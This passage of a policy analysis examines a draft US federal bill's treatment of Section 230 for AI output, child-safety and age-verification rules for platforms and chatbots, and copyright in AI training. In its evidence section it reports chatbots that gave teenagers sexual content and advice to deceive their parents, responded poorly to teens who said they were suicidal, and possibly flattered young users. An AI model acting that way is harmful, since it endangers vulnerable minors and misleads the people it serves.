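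The arguments against protecting AI output are stronger. Carson told the Senate hearing that the user writes a prompt, but the company designs the model, selects its training data and decides how to deploy it. Two other witnesses, Daphne Keller of Stanford and Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, defended Section 230 but agreed that it does not cover AI output. According to GZERO Media, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch said during oral argument in 2023 that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting content.

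Some cases will be harder, because a user can push a model into a harmful answer that its safeguards would normally prevent. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). But a company that is even partly responsible for content counts as a provider of it, so a co-creator would have trouble using Section 230 as a defense.

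Courts have not settled the question, but recent cases favor plaintiffs. In Bouck v. Meta, investors said they had lost money to fraudulent Facebook advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped write. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to apply Section 230 at that stage, reasoning that the scammers had inspired the language but Meta had created it. On the same day, he dismissed a similar suit, Suddeth v. Meta, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the Bouck plaintiffs lost anyway in June, because federal securities law barred their state claims.

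AI companies often do not raise Section 230 as a defense. One interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not done so in the lawsuit against it. Google did not rely on it either when it tried to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says its AI falsely described him as a criminal and a sexual abuser. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) considered Google's three arguments, about damages, publication and malice, and let the case proceed.

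Congress has not clarified whether Section 230 covers AI output. In *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), the think tank ITIF asked Congress to extend the law to such output, while Senator Hawley proposed the same year to exclude generative AI. Title III would settle the question by repealing Section 230, but a one-line exclusion like Hawley's would also settle it while preserving the law's protection for the rest of the internet.

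### A forum post, an AI summary and an invented conviction

If a forum user falsely writes that a local dentist was convicted of fraud, Section 230 now protects the forum, so the dentist can sue only the user, who may be anonymous or broke. After repeal, she could sue the forum too. If courts followed Cubby, she would probably have to show that the forum knew or should have known about the libel, for example because she had complained. Courts that followed Stratton Oakmont could instead apply the stricter rules for publishers to a forum that moderates.

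Now suppose the forum puts an AI summary above the discussion. If the summary accurately repeats one user's accusation that the dentist committed fraud, the forum can argue that it only condensed someone else's information. The dentist can reply that the forum's own software chose the words. If the user had written only that a patient sued the dentist, and the software changed the lawsuit to a conviction, the forum would have a much weaker defense because its software would have added the damaging claim.

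A German court has held Google responsible for this kind of mistake. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the court found Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishers to scams, although the connections appeared in none of the cited sources. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. German law does not bind American judges, but they would face a similar question about who created the statement.

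In the last example, a patient asks a chatbot about the dentist, and the chatbot invents the conviction. No other person provided the accusation, so Section 230 almost certainly does not apply. The dentist could still lose, because she would have to prove defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because of warnings to users, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

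| What happened | Does Section 230 protect the company today? | What repeal would change |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts the accusation on a forum | Yes | The dentist could sue the forum |
| The forum's AI summary repeats it accurately | Unclear | The forum would lose a possible defense |
| The AI summary turns a lawsuit into a conviction | Probably not | Little |
| A chatbot invents the conviction | Almost certainly not | Almost nothing |
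| The patient posts the chatbot's answer on the forum | The forum, yes; the chatbot's developer, probably not | The dentist could sue the forum |

The last row shows where repeal would matter most for AI. Carson told the senators that Section 230 clearly protects Facebook when a user posts an AI-generated image there. Without that protection, platforms would face more risk from AI-generated fakes that users upload, in addition to the liability for digital replicas under Title XII.

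### The case for repeal

Supporters of repeal say that Section 230 lets companies profit from harm that other people suffer. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who sues social media companies, told the hearing about a 12-year-old girl whom Snapchat's friend recommendations had connected to a sexual predator, who groomed and raped her. A court dismissed her suit against the company because of Section 230, though Bergman said the judge found that result offensive to the conscience. Bergman argued that companies would design safer products if they had to pay for such harm.

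Blackburn told the hearing that she had come to support repeal because large technology companies had proved "incapable of regulating or policing themselves". In the announcement from Senator Durbin's office, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that Congress in 1996 wanted to give small companies room to innovate, but that many of them are now worth billions or trillions of dollars.

These are good arguments for changing the law, but they don't show that Congress has to repeal all of it. Plaintiffs can already get around Section 230 by challenging a product's design, as they did in the California trial that ended in a verdict against Meta and YouTube. Bergman himself told the senators, "I don't favor the repeal". He wanted Congress to let cases like his clients' proceed while keeping protection for ordinary publishing decisions. Carson suggested treating algorithmic optimization as the platform's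 own speech, which would expose its recommendations to lawsuits without making every host liable for every post.

A supporter of the sunset could answer that Congress has discussed such reforms for years without passing them, and that only a deadline will make companies accept them.

### Over-removal and the cost to small sites

The main objection to repeal is that platforms would remove too much. A platform that receives a complaint about a post often can't tell whether the post is true, and it gains almost nothing by defending it. Keller said platforms already receive huge numbers of false complaints under copyright law and European rules, and have strong incentives to comply. Farid Johnson expected them to delete accusations that later turn out to be true. The Stratton Oakmont case is an example, because two of the brokerage's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

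Platforms could also moderate less, hoping that courts would treat them like CompuServe rather than Prodigy. Advertisers and users of large social networks would dislike that, so those networks seem more likely to remove content instead. A small forum with no staff might prefer to close its comments.

Small sites would also struggle with legal costs. Keller cited Veoh, a video site similar to YouTube that won its case but went bankrupt doing so. Veoh was fighting a copyright suit, which Section 230 does not cover, but its bankruptcy shows that a winning defense can ruin a company. Title III has no exemption for small services. It would also remove the protection for individual users, including volunteer moderators and people who repost what others have written.

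Reason and Techdirt criticized the litigation costs of Blackburn's plan before the draft text existed. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad*, Brown (2025) quoted Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who warned that the December exception would replace quick dismissals with "discovery, depositions, and trials". Platforms would have to prove that they had not facilitated a crime. The criticism applies more strongly to the March draft, under which a plaintiff would not have to allege that a platform had facilitated anything. The August ruling weakens the criticism slightly, because platforms in the western states have already lost some of their protection from long cases. Still, Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, treats that ruling as a warning of what small services face when they have to fight suits that Section 230 ultimately bars.

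The First Amendment would still protect platforms after repeal. Much of the material that parents object to, including many posts that promote eating disorders, is lawful speech, and the government can't simply order platforms to remove it. The Supreme Court has also held that a state can't punish booksellers for obscene books without showing that they knew what the books contained. Bergman told the senators that courts could use such precedents to separate protected speech from the rest. But the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* overview concludes that the First Amendment would probably protect platforms less than the statute does. Constitutional defenses can also depend on disputed facts, such as what a platform knew, which makes them slower and more expensive to prove.

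### Whether repeal would reduce censorship

Blackburn also presents repeal as a remedy for censorship. In December 2025, she said technology companies had used Section 230 to "censor conservative voices" and that repeal would "restore true freedom of speech". Repeal would end platforms' immunity for removing posts as well as for hosting them. Users who sued a platform for deleting their accounts would no longer lose automatically because of the statute.

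That user would still need a legal claim, and few are available. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and most platforms' terms let them remove posts. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court's majority also treated content moderation as activity the First Amendment can protect. A user might win if a platform broke a specific promise, for example by deleting posts its contract said it would keep.

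Meanwhile, the platform would have a new reason to delete controversial posts, because it could be liable for leaving them up. If a user accused a senator of taking bribes, the platform could be sued for defamation for hosting the post but would face little legal risk for removing it. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, shares Blackburn's complaint about censorship and once called for total repeal. He told the hearing that he now fears a repeal or sunset would produce "more censorship".

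Cruz's prediction is more convincing than Blackburn's, because repeal would help a few users challenge removals but give platforms a financial reason to remove far more content. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, described a more direct approach at the same hearing. Under his Collude Act, a social media company whose moderation violated someone's First Amendment rights would lose its Section 230 protection, and that person could sue.

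## Child safety rules for platforms and chatbots

Titles IV and V would set rules in advance for how companies treat young users, whereas Titles I, III and VII would mostly make it easier to hold companies responsible after someone is hurt. Title IV is a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and covers social media, games, messaging and streaming. Title V is the GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue) and covers chatbots. The two bills had different sponsors and fit together poorly. Title IV includes a disclaimer that it does not require age checks, while Title V would make every chatbot user in the country prove their age.

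### Which services Title IV covers

Title IV applies to online platforms, online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. A minor is anyone under 17, and a child is anyone under 13. An online platform is a service that is mainly a community forum for material its users post, such as Instagram or TikTok. The draft exempts email, most video calls and text messaging, nonprofits, schools, libraries, news sites and business software, among others. A streaming service that chooses its own programs, as Netflix does, can comply by meeting a shorter list of duties, including parental controls and limits on autoplay.

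A standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT probably falls outside Title IV. It isn't a game or a streaming service, its users talk to software instead of posting in a forum, and "messaging application" normally means an app that carries messages between people. The best argument for including it is that the draft never defines that term, and a conversation with a chatbot looks much like a text conversation.

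Title IV could apply to a chatbot inside a larger service. If a social network adds a chatbot that makes teenagers open the app more often, the chatbot could count as one of the network's design features, which Title IV regulates. Title IV might also cover a companion app if its main attraction is a public library of characters that users have made and shared. Whether Title IV applies to a piece of chatbot software could therefore depend on the app that uses it.

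### Design features and the seven harms

Covered platforms would have to use reasonable care when they create and implement "any design feature". A design feature is anything that encourages minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more. The examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, badges, in-game purchases and filters that change how a person looks. The platform's care must aim to prevent and reduce seven groups of harm to minors:

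1. Eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior.
2. Depression and anxiety disorders that have verifiable, diagnosable symptoms and relate to compulsive use.
3. Patterns of use that indicate compulsive use.
4. Physical violence, or online harassment serious enough to affect a major life activity.
5. Sexual exploitation and abuse.
6. The distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling.
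7. Financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

As in Title I, the company must have been able to foresee the harm, and the feature must have contributed to it. Suppose a video app detects that a 15-year-old lingers on dieting clips and starts sending her midnight notifications about new ones, and she develops an eating disorder. The FTC could challenge the notifications and the personalized recommendations. It could not fault the app for letting her search for dieting videos, because the duty does not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content. Officials also may not base enforcement of the duty on the viewpoints users express in protected speech.

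The duty applies even if the platform doesn't know a particular user's age. For example, if a platform could foresee that midnight notifications would harm teenagers in general, it would have to take care in how it uses them. Most of Title IV's other rules apply only to users whom the platform "knows" are minors. A platform counts as knowing this, even without being told, if the circumstances would make it obvious to a reasonable person, such as when a profile names the user's ninth-grade class.

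Only the FTC could enforce the platforms' duty of care. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, disclosures and audits, but section 419 would bar them from basing a state-law claim on a breach of the federal duty. Title I would let them enforce a broader duty against chatbot developers. A state could therefore sue over a chatbot that worsened a girl's eating disorder, but only the FTC could bring a similar case about a video feed, unless the state had its own law to rely on.

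### Default settings, parental tools and audits

A platform would have to offer users it knows are under 17 controls that limit who can contact them, hide their personal data from others, restrict location sharing and curb features such as autoplay. These users could also turn off personalized recommendations and see posts in chronological order. Each control would default to the most protective setting the platform offers.

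The draft does not make clear who could loosen these settings. They apply "unless otherwise enabled by the parent", which could mean that only a parent may change them. But the draft guarantees parents the power to change settings only for children under 13. The parents of a 16-year-old are entitled only to view her settings. If she wanted to turn autoplay back on, a cautious platform might ask for her parents' permission without having to give them a way to grant it.

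Parents of any minor could restrict purchases, see how much time the minor spends on the platform and limit that time. These tools would be on by default for children under 13, and platforms would have to tell young users when the tools are active. The draft does not require platforms to show parents a minor's messages, searches or contacts. Platforms could not facilitate advertisements for alcohol, tobacco, cannabis, narcotics or gambling to users they know are minors.

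Every covered platform would need a way for people to report harm to a minor. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users in the United States would have 10 days to respond substantively, and a smaller one would have 21 days. If a report involves an imminent threat, such as a stranger blackmailing a boy with a nude photograph, a platform of any size would have to respond as quickly as the danger requires.

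Forums with more than 10 million monthly American users would also have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit. The report would state how many minors the platform knows it has and the mean and median time they spend there, and assess whether the safeguards work. Auditors would have to consult parents and youth experts, and platforms would have to give the auditors all relevant material. Outside researchers have rarely had figures like these. A platform could make its numbers look better by learning less about its users' ages, although auditors would have to look beyond the ages users declare.

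Two details need fixing. The FTC would have 18 months to explain when it will assume that a platform knew a user's age, but the rules would also take effect after 18 months, so platforms might not get the explanation until the day they had to comply. The definition of geolocation refers to an amendment to children's privacy law in section 431(a), but section 431 contains no such amendment.

### Switching off personalized ranking

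Subtitle B of Title IV would protect adults as well as minors. It covers forums that rank content with an "opaque algorithm", meaning one that uses personal data the user did not provide for that purpose. These forums would have to tell users about the algorithm and let them switch easily to a version that uses only data they have expressly provided.

For example, if a woman follows three gardening channels, the alternative feed could show her those channels and rank search results by the words she types. It could not use her viewing history to infer that she is pregnant and show her videos about babies. The platform could not charge her more for switching. It would also have to disclose what its usual algorithm is designed to increase, such as time spent on the platform, though it could withhold trade secrets.

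The draft exempts travel review sites but not small forums. The right would not normally extend to chatbots, because this subtitle also defines an online platform as a community forum.

### Proof of age for every chatbot user

Title V would require anyone who offers an AI chatbot in the United States to make users create an account and verify their age. When the title took effect, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the holders verified their age, and they would have to review verified accounts periodically. Chatbots that people can now use without an account would have to require one. The same might apply to a search engine if its AI answers made it a chatbot under the draft's broad definition.

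A company could check ages by asking for government identification or using another "commercially reasonable" method that reliably separates adults from minors. Having users tick a box or type a birth date would not be enough. Software that estimates age from a face might qualify for most users, but it cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

The draft requires each user to undergo "each reasonable age verification measure used by the covered entity", which could make the checks much more burdensome than the drafters presumably intended. Companies often offer a choice of methods, so that someone without a passport can use a face scan instead. Read literally, the clause would require a company that accepts both to make every user do both. Changing "each reasonable" to "at least one reasonable" would solve the problem.

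Companies could collect only the data they need for an age check, would have to encrypt it in transit and could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. They could hire an outside firm to run the checks but would remain liable for mistakes. They also could not share the age data with "any other entity", so an outside firm would probably have to collect documents directly from users.

### AI companions, warnings and penalties

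If the check shows that a user is under 18, the company would have to block that user from its AI companions. The draft makes no exception, even if a parent consents or a doctor recommends the service.

The effect depends heavily on what counts as a companion. A human-like chatbot's design need only "facilitate" simulated friendship or emotional interaction for the chatbot to qualify. An app that sells virtual girlfriends clearly does. General chatbots have a wider purpose, but many speak in a human-sounding voice, remember personal details and play characters on request. The US Attorney General could argue that these features facilitate simulated friendship. A company could respond by giving minors a plainer version or excluding them.

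Some rules would protect users of every age. Chatbots would have to disclose every 30 minutes that they are AI systems, and they could not claim to be human or licensed professionals. At the start of each conversation and regularly afterward, they would also have to tell users that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a professional. Even a hospital's own chatbot would have to give this disclaimer, unless it was narrow enough to fall outside the draft's definition of a chatbot.

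Title V would also create two federal crimes, each with a fine of up to $100,000 per offense and no prison term. One covers people who design, develop or offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of encouraging minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct. The other covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age.

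When his bill passed committee, Hawley described the criminal penalties as aimed at companies whose chatbots "engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors" (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The wording in Blackburn's draft goes further, because prosecutors would not have to show that any minor had used the chatbot. A determined teenager can probably draw almost any capable chatbot into a sexual story, so liability would depend heavily on what courts considered reckless. A developer that found the problem in testing and released the chatbot unchanged would risk conviction, while one that added filters and kept checking them would have a good defense.

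The civil penalty is also up to $100,000 for each violation of the rules on accounts, age checks, notices and companions. The draft does not specify how to count violations. If each unverified account counted as a violation, a small app with 1,000 such accounts could face a penalty of up to $100 million.

### Two teenagers and three apps

The draft would treat 16-year-olds and 17-year-olds differently on social networks but the same on general chatbots and companion apps.

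| Service | The 16-year-old | The 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | Protective default settings, parental tools and limits on advertising, if the network knows she is under 17 | None of these; he can switch off personalized ranking, as adults can |
| General chatbot | May use it after an age check, with regular notices | Same |
| Companion app | Barred | Barred until he turns 18 |

If a social network has its own chatbot, Title V would require the network to check the age of every chatbot user, and the result would count as knowledge under Title IV. But Title V separates users only into adults and minors under 18. The network could not tell from a result of "minor" whether a user was 16 and entitled to Title IV's safeguards, or 17 and not entitled to them. It would have to collect exact ages or apply the safeguards to 17-year-olds too. A single age limit for both titles would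 avoid this problem.

Title V permits minors to use general chatbots, but the girl's account would stay frozen because she could not provide age data that the company could verify. She has no driver's license or passport, and the company's face scan gives an uncertain result. The company could not assume that she was a minor and let her in.

Both siblings would lose the companion app. They might ask the general chatbot to play a character instead, or find a foreign service that ignores American law. If the general chatbot played the brother's girlfriend every evening, the company would have trouble arguing that it had not offered him a companion.

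### Evidence on teenagers and chatbots

Many American teenagers have tried AI companions, but estimates depend on the definition. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of these, 72% had used a companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of the users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers later that year, 64% had used a chatbot, but only 9% had used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps. Many teenagers in the first survey were therefore probably using general chatbots for company, and Title V might not prevent this use.

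A study by Ryan Brewster and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in October 2025, provides some of the better evidence for treating companion chatbots separately. The researchers tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in trouble, for example with suicidal thoughts or after a sexual assault. General assistants responded appropriately about four times in five, and companions about one time in five. The researchers used scripted conversations, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

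Advocacy groups have found worse results in longer tests. In 2025, adult testers from ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative spent 50 hours using Character.AI accounts registered to children and recorded 669 harmful interactions, including sexual conversations and advice to deceive parents. The testers were looking for harm, so ordinary children may encounter it less often, but an app that was safe for children would not have produced hundreds of examples. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

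It is much harder to show that chatbots worsen young people's mental health. In a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 adults, those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The experiment also included no minors.

Together, these findings give Congress good reason to require safeguards, particularly for conversations that involve suicide or are sexual. They provide weaker support for banning companions completely, because no one has shown how much harm the average teenage user suffers or whether safer companions would reduce it. The lawsuits also suggest that the line between companions and other chatbots is in the wrong place. The 14-year-old in the Garcia case used a companion app, but 16-year-old Adam Raine used ChatGPT.

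### Privacy, access and the alternatives to a ban

Supporters of the GUARD Act think companies have had enough chances to protect children voluntarily. At the committee vote, Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had learned from social media not to rely on companies to regulate themselves, and that he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his office. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves attended the vote.

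Critics object most to the age checks. Civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and Title V would connect those conversations to an account whose owner has proved their age, often with an identity document. A breach could expose these records. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from an outside contractor, including some that users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

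Title V limits how long companies may keep such data, which would help. A supporter could add that adults already show identification to buy alcohol, but a shop assistant who glances at a license does not keep a copy or a record of the customer's secrets. It would be better to have a phone confirm only that its owner is an adult. Title IV orders a study of age checks by devices and operating systems, but the report would be due a year after enactment, about six months after Title V would require companies to check everyone.

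Title IV may also push platforms toward age checks, even though section 422 states that the title does not require them. In June 2026, Joe Mullin wrote in Techdirt that a similar disclaimer in the House version of KOSA "starts to look hollow" beside the rest of the bill. He predicted that companies facing different rules for different services would decide that checking everyone was safest. His reasoning also applies to Blackburn's draft, under which a platform can be liable for failing to notice that a user is 15. The pressure is weaker than under Title V, though, because the FTC would need reliable evidence that the platform should have known a specific user's age, and the platform would not have to collect new data to find out.

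A ban would also cut off teenagers who benefit. Ryan McBain and colleagues published a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those had found it helpful. People can find advice helpful without getting better, and they might rate a chatbot as helpful because it flatters them. But some of these young people may have had nobody else to ask, and Title V's definition of a companion includes chatbots designed for "therapeutic communication".

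Opponents of the ban therefore propose narrower rules. ITIF, the think tank that criticized the chatbot duty, recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification and blanket bans copy social media policies that did not work. Several senators have proposed bills closer to this approach:

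- Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which focuses on child safety, privacy and the role of parents, as described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

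The Kim and Husted approach targets the conduct that worries parents most, and it avoids deciding whether a friendly general chatbot is a companion. But a company cannot switch off romance for children without some idea of which users are children, so even these narrower rules require age estimation. More mistakes could be acceptable than under Title V, because an adult mistaken for a child would lose one feature instead of the whole account.

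### Age checks and the First Amendment

Recent rulings have made age checks easier to defend, but they do not settle whether Title V is constitutional. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld 6–3 a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual content harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

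That decision relied on the state's power to keep minors away from this kind of material. Title V would require adults to prove their age even to ask a chatbot for a recipe. Because most of what chatbots write is lawful for a 15-year-old to read, a court could well apply a stricter test to Title V.

Laws covering broader services have had mixed results in court. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent rules for social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That December, a federal judge blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to verify every customer's age, and Texas appealed. The judge compared the law to making bookstores check everyone's age at the door. The comparison fits Title V quite closely, because it also requires the check before anyone knows what the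 person wants to read.

Companies that offer companions could also challenge the ban on them as a restriction on protected speech. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the games were protected speech and that the state had not proved they caused harm. The companies could make the same argument, and gaps in the evidence that companions cause harm would help them. The government could answer that, unlike a game, a companion responds to one child's emotions for months, and that courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

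Title IV's duty of care is easier to defend in court when a feature causes harm regardless of content. A midnight notification can keep a child awake whether it concerns football or dieting. Applying the duty to recommendations is harder to defend, because a feed of dieting videos may cause an eating disorder when a feed of football videos would not. If the FTC punished a platform for the first feed but not the second, the platform could argue that the agency was regulating speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its limits on personalized feeds for minors while a legal challenge continued. Those limits apply regardless of what the posts are about, so the ruling supports Title IV's default settings more than its duty of care.

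### Where the two source bills stand

The Senate passed an earlier version of KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The chambers now disagree mainly about the duty of care. In June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a package containing a revised KOSA without that duty (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the revised version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*), and several senators considered the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

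The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the package for the opposite reason. *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026) described it as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging. Restoring the duty of care would please the senators but not the foundation.

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA and sent it to the full Senate, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). Blackburn, the bill's lead co-sponsor, said companies would have to accept responsibility for "the foreseeable harms that their products cause". The committee's package would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026).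 Title V of Blackburn's draft does not provide for such accounts and would not let parents permit an AI companion for a child.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, sending it to the full Senate, according to Senator Hawley's office. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported the vote as 22 to 0. In June, the White House offered to support KOSA and federal age verification in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*).

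Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, advocates hoped that the annual defense bill could include child safety measures, but the measure senators had put in a proposed amendment was a different bill, by Hawley and Durbin. It would let more victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

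## Copyright and AI training

Chatbots learn to write from text that people wrote, much of it under copyright. Developers who train on it without permission usually rely on fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying. Title XV of Blackburn's draft would remove that defense. Title XIII, the TRAIN Act, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work.

### Copying and fair use

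Copyright gives the owner of a novel, song or photograph the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. It protects an author's expression, such as the wording of a novel, but not facts, ideas or a general style.

To train a language model, a developer first copies works by downloading or scanning them, then stores them in a dataset and splits the text into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The finished model can memorize and reproduce passages, especially those that appear many times in the dataset, though it does not contain the dataset itself.

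To decide whether copying without permission was fair, courts weigh four factors, as the law firm Reed Smith explains:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.
2. The nature of the original work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the user copied.
4. The effect on the market for the original.

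No single factor decides whether copying is fair use. A critic can quote three sentences of a novel in a review but can't post the whole novel online. Copying whole works can still be fair, though. In 2015, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the Authors Guild, an organization of American writers, and let Google scan millions of books for a search tool that showed readers only snippets. AI developers also copy whole works for a new purpose, but their models can write text that competes with the originals, which Google's search tool could not do.

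### What courts have decided

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco sided with language model developers on copyright claims over training, but for different reasons.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, and compared it to a person reading to learn to write. He also considered it fair for Anthropic to scan the millions of printed books it had bought, but ruled that it could not build a permanent library from the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. But Alsup had already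 ruled that the training itself was lawful, so the settlement is better evidence of the price of piracy.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

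The only appeals ruling so far concerns a different kind of AI. Ross Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. As Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant", so that the software could learn which passages answer which questions. The contractors based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. The search engine showed users only the opinions, which are free of copyright.

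In February 2025, the trial judge ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He was the first US judge to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

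Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. On appeal, Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross also harmed the market for licensing training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. That reading would threaten most AI developers, because publishers now sell training licenses. It would also contradict Alsup and Chhabria, who both refused to count lost license fees as market harm. But the court's summary of its holding relies on direct competition, and the judges emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

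Some differences from the chatbot cases favor copyright owners, and others favor AI developers. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that headnotes are not very creative, which suggests that novelists deserve at least as much protection. But Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with any one book. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies protection when there are very few ways to express an idea. Merger matters here because a legal rule can be stated briefly in only so many ways.

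Ross asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had "asked the wrong question" at every turn, as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported. The court refused on December 2, 2026, and Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). For now, the decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and the two California rulings bind no other court.

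### What would no longer be fair use

Section 1501 of the draft would exclude from fair use the "unauthorized reproduction, copying, or computational processing" of copyrighted works to train, fine-tune, develop or create AI, so courts would not weigh the four fair use factors in such cases.

The change would create an odd contrast between publishing a work and training AI on it. In April 2026, the Third Circuit found that a company called UpCodes was probably making fair use of copyrighted technical standards when it posted them online, because the standards had become part of building codes. Under the draft, UpCodes could still post the standards, but it could not rely on fair use to train a chatbot that answers builders' questions about them.

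The draft does not define "unauthorized". The natural meaning is "without the copyright owner's permission", and buying a book does not give the buyer permission to copy it, so the scanning that Alsup allowed would become infringement. An open license could count as permission if the developer followed its terms, though a requirement to credit the author would be difficult to meet for a chatbot trained on millions of works. Works whose copyright has expired, such as Jane Austen's novels, would remain free to use.

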